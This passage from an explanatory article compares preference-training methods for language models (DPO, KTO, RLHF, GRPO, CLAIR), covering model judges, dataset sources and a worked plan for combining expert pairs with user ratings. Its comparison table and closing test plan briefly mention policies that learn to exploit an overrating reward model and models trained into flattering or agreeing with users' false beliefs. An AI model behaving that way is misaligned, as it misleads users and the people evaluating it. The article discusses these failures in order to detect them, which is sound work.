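Comparisons of these methods depend heavily on how researchers choose the settings. KTO works best with a learning rate two to ten times higher than DPO's, so giving both the same rate, as Li did, probably puts KTO at a disadvantage. The effect may be larger for SimPO, a variant of DPO that has no reference model and averages the log-probability over a response's tokens. Li set SimPO's beta to 0.1, and SimPO was the worst of the preference methods on the 1.5-billion-parameter model and the best on the 7-billion one. Geng and colleagues tried beta values from 2 to 10 on an 8-billion-parameter model, and their best SimPO result was a point below DPO's.

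Careful tuning takes many training runs. *Intrinsic Mutual Information as a Modulator for Preference Optimization* (2026) counts three settings for KTO: beta and the weights for the two kinds of label. Trying every combination of three values for each would take 27 training runs, even with the learning rate fixed. Spangher and colleagues ran a search of that size, but over a different set of parameters that left out the two weights.

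On-policy data can matter more than the loss. The version of DPO that Spangher and colleagues tested collected new preferences during training, so its lead of 10 to 12 points over KTO isn't evidence about ordinary DPO on a fixed dataset. Their best result on summaries, a 75% win rate, came from group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a relative of PPO. GRPO samples several responses to each prompt and compares each score with the group's average, so it doesn't need a value function. When Karouzos and colleagues moved from Reddit posts to news articles, GRPO's win rate fell by 4 points, while DPO's fell by 32.

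The same experiment shows that reinforcement learning can make a model worse. The win rate on Reddit summaries fell from 59.6% after SFT to 44.3% after PPO. The researchers attribute this partly to PPO's instability, and suspect that PPO did well on news because the model forgot the Reddit style rather than because it learned to summarise better.

The starting model can also change the result. When the Llama model was trained with KTO directly from the pretrained model, 70.5% of its responses about violence were safe, compared with only 35.5% when SFT on the cybercrime data came first.

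Some benchmarks mostly measure format. Before training, Li's 3-billion-parameter model answered 62.9% of the mathematics questions correctly, but only 10.7% both correctly and in the format the strict test required. Methods that teach the format can therefore gain many points without improving the model's mathematics. On the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the scores of five methods spanned 19.3 points on the school mathematics test but only 0.54 points on a harder one.

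Chance also affects close results. Li trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model five times with each of 20 losses, including DPO, KTO and APO, and found none significantly better than plain DPO. He concludes that developers can safely use plain DPO, which is reasonable advice for a first attempt. But the experiment could have missed differences that a developer would care about, because the best variant averaged 4.1 points more than DPO and still failed the significance test after correction for the number of comparisons.

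### What a model can show as judge

None of these studies had people rank the methods. Spangher and colleagues put their judge's accuracy at 70%. If its mistakes were random, even a model that always gave the better response would win only about 70% of the time. GRPO's win rate was higher, at 75%. This could be luck, since there were only 200 prompts, or the judge's mistakes could favour the trained models.

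Karouzos and colleagues compared GPT-5-nano's judgments with people's on 60 questions from an engineering advice forum and 60 from a cooking one. The model agreed with people 62–80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other (69–77%). This supports using it to compare the average helpfulness of answers on those forums. The researchers didn't report a similar check for summaries, where GPT-5-nano missed an obvious fault.

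The fault appeared when they trained models on synthetic pairs in which a stronger model's summary was always preferred to the original. DPO's win rate on news rose from 58.1% to 78.5%, but the summaries became repetitive. About 10% of them followed the stronger model's template, opening with "The article discusses" and then covering what the author argues and recommends, compared with about 0.2% of the human-written summaries. Each summary read well on its own, and the judge saw only one from the trained model at a time, but a person who read 20 in a row would probably have noticed the repetition.

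The judge's instructions matter too. Models trained on the engineering forum often answered cooking questions like engineers, and the original judge rated these answers as helpful. When the researchers told the judge to consider whether an answer suited the forum, most of these models' win rates fell by 3 to 4 points.

A model judge can therefore compare many checkpoints at low cost on a quality once people have confirmed its judgements of that quality. Its scores can't show that users will approve of the finished model, especially if the training data was labelled by a similar model that tends to prefer the same responses.

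### What developers used in 2025 and 2026

Published accounts mostly describe open models. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025), a study of preference datasets, reports that DPO is the most widely adopted method for training on preferences because it is simple and efficient. Spangher and colleagues say that PPO has become less popular. For reinforcement learning, many developers now use GRPO, which can take its scores from a reward model or a program that checks answers.

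Preference training is now one of several training stages. The developers of Olmo 3 used SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning on checkable answers. This order makes sense if preferences shape qualities such as tone and clarity, while programs check mathematics and code. Ivison and colleagues' DPO results are consistent with this split. Preference training improved instruction-following and truthfulness, by 8 points or more in the best cases, but no dataset changed the factual knowledge score by more than about a point.

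The preference data for the open projects Olmo 3, SmolLM3 and LLM-jp-4 came mostly from models' judgements or from a rule that always labelled the larger model's response as preferred.

Cost is one reason, and better benchmark results are another. In tests by Ivison and colleagues, 61,000 pairs rated by GPT-4 gave an average score of 61.0, while the best human-annotated dataset gave 58.1 with 159,000 pairs. Some of those benchmarks used a model as judge, which may have favoured the GPT-4 data.

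Developers still use human annotation. In 2025, NVIDIA paid people to compare responses, and OpenAI trained on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. These examples don't show how much of the annotation behind the leading commercial models comes from people.

### The four methods side by side

| | RLHF | DPO | KTO | CLAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What it does | Trains a reward model, then the policy | Trains the policy | Trains the policy | Makes preference pairs for another method to train on |
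| Input | Comparisons, plus prompts that need no labels | Preference pairs | Single responses with binary labels | Prompts, the model being trained and a reviser |
| Usual annotator | Workers, experts or a model | Workers, experts or a model | Users, or whoever labelled the pairs that the developer splits | A stronger language model |
| What the annotator is assumed to be like | Judges by one scale of quality that everyone shares, with random mistakes | The same as for RLHF, and has compared the responses that matter | Uses the same standard as other annotators, and is probably wrong when strongly contradicting the policy | Always improves the response and changes little else |
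| What happens when this is false | The policy learns to write responses that the reward model overrates | The policy treats chance votes as certain, or unjudged responses become more likely | Training ignores correct but unusual labels, or spreads habits that users like, such as flattery | The reviser's errors and habits become part of the preferred responses |
| What to monitor | Human ratings of new samples as the reward rises, KL divergence and length | Log-probabilities of preferred and rejected responses separately, and loss on held-out pairs | Implicit rewards for each kind of label, and how many labels have almost no effect | Blind human comparisons of revisions with originals, and features that appear mostly in revisions |

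### Starting from the data

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends DPO for paired data and KTO when only binary feedback is available. That is a good starting point, but the choice also depends on where the responses came from and who judged them. If a program can check the answers for some tasks, the developer should use it for those tasks and save preference annotations for the rest.

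1. **Pairs.** Start with DPO, because it needs only two models and little tuning. If another model wrote the responses, first use SFT on the preferred ones. If DPO helps but then stops improving the model, collect new pairs from the current policy and repeat, an approach that Raheja and Pochhi call iterative DPO. RLHF is worth the extra work when there are many thousands of comparisons and plenty of unlabelled prompts, or when the developer needs to combine the reward with other signals.
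2. **Binary labels.** Use KTO if the labels come from casual users and contain many random mistakes. If specialists gave them, also try the classifier loss of Jung and colleagues, which keeps learning from labels that contradict the policy.
3. **Ratings.** If one annotator rated several responses to the same prompt, make pairs from those with clearly different ratings and use DPO. Otherwise, turn the ratings into binary labels for KTO. Comparing each rating with that annotator's own average helps to correct for strict and lenient annotators.
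4. **No labels, but a stronger model.** Sample two responses from the model being trained and have the stronger model choose between them, or have it revise one response, as in CLAIR. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues got better results from judged pairs with DPO and from revisions with APO-zero. In either case, people should check a few hundred of the resulting pairs before training begins.

### A team with 2,000 expert pairs and 50,000 thumbs

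Suppose a team has 2,000 pairs that experts judged once each, and 50,000 thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings from users, 45,000 up and 5,000 down. Experts and users may want different things, so the team should first ask the experts to label a few hundred of the responses users rated. If the experts reject many of the responses users liked, training on more user ratings will only teach the model users' mistakes.

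The team should also set aside 500 expert pairs for checking the model during training, which leaves 1,500 to train on. Gao and colleagues found that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Their reward models were small, so 2,000 isn't a firm limit, but falling below it is a good reason to try DPO before RLHF.

The thumbs suit KTO. The recommended range for the ratio of the two groups' total weights is 1 to 1.5, so

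1 ≤ (λ_D × 45,000) / (λ_U × 5,000) ≤ 1.5

With λ_D at 1, λ_U should be between 6 and 9. If the team left both weights at 1, thumbs-up labels would have nine times the total weight of thumbs-down labels.

The choice within this range also determines how popular a kind of response must be before training makes it more likely. Its ratio of approvals to disapprovals has to exceed λ_U/λ_D. With λ_U at 9, it needs more than 90% approval, which is the average for this data. With λ_U at 6, it needs more than about 86%. Responses with 88% approval would become less likely at 9 and more likely at 6. The team could start at 6, which sets the lower threshold, and try 9 if the model keeps habits that users dislike.

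Mistaken thumbs-down labels do more damage when their weights are high. If 2% of all clicks were accidental, about 900 of the 5,000 thumbs-down labels (18%) would be mistakes, compared with about 80 of the 45,000 thumbs-up labels. The team should therefore check the thumbs-down labels first and see whether they cluster on one subject, because KTO might otherwise train the model to avoid that subject instead of answering better.

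Batch size also matters, because if one label in ten is a thumbs-down, 43% of random batches of 8 would contain no thumbs-down, compared with about 3% of batches of 32. The team could start with a beta of 0.1 and a learning rate a few times higher than it would use for DPO.

After KTO, the team can run DPO on the 1,500 expert pairs, with the KTO-trained model as the reference model. Training on the expert pairs last gives the experts' judgements more influence. If the team instead split the pairs into 3,000 labels and mixed them with the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the expert labels would make up less than 6% of the data. DPO can easily overfit to these pairs because each has only one vote, so training should stop when the loss on the 500 held-out pairs stops falling.

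The team should compare this model with one trained by DPO on the expert pairs alone. Experts can judge both models' responses to new prompts without knowing which model wrote them. With 200 comparisons, the team has about an 80% chance of detecting a true win rate of 60%. For a true win rate of 55%, the same chance requires about 780 comparisons. Some prompts should include a user's false belief, to test whether the thumbs ratings have taught the model to agree with users. If adding the thumbs ratings doesn't clearly help, the simpler model is the safer choice.

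If the team also has a stronger model, it could have that model revise the 5,000 responses that users disliked. Users have signalled that something was wrong with each of these responses, so a revision is more likely to be an improvement than in ordinary CLAIR data. The experts would still need to compare a sample of the revisions with the originals, because a thumbs-down doesn't show what the user disliked.
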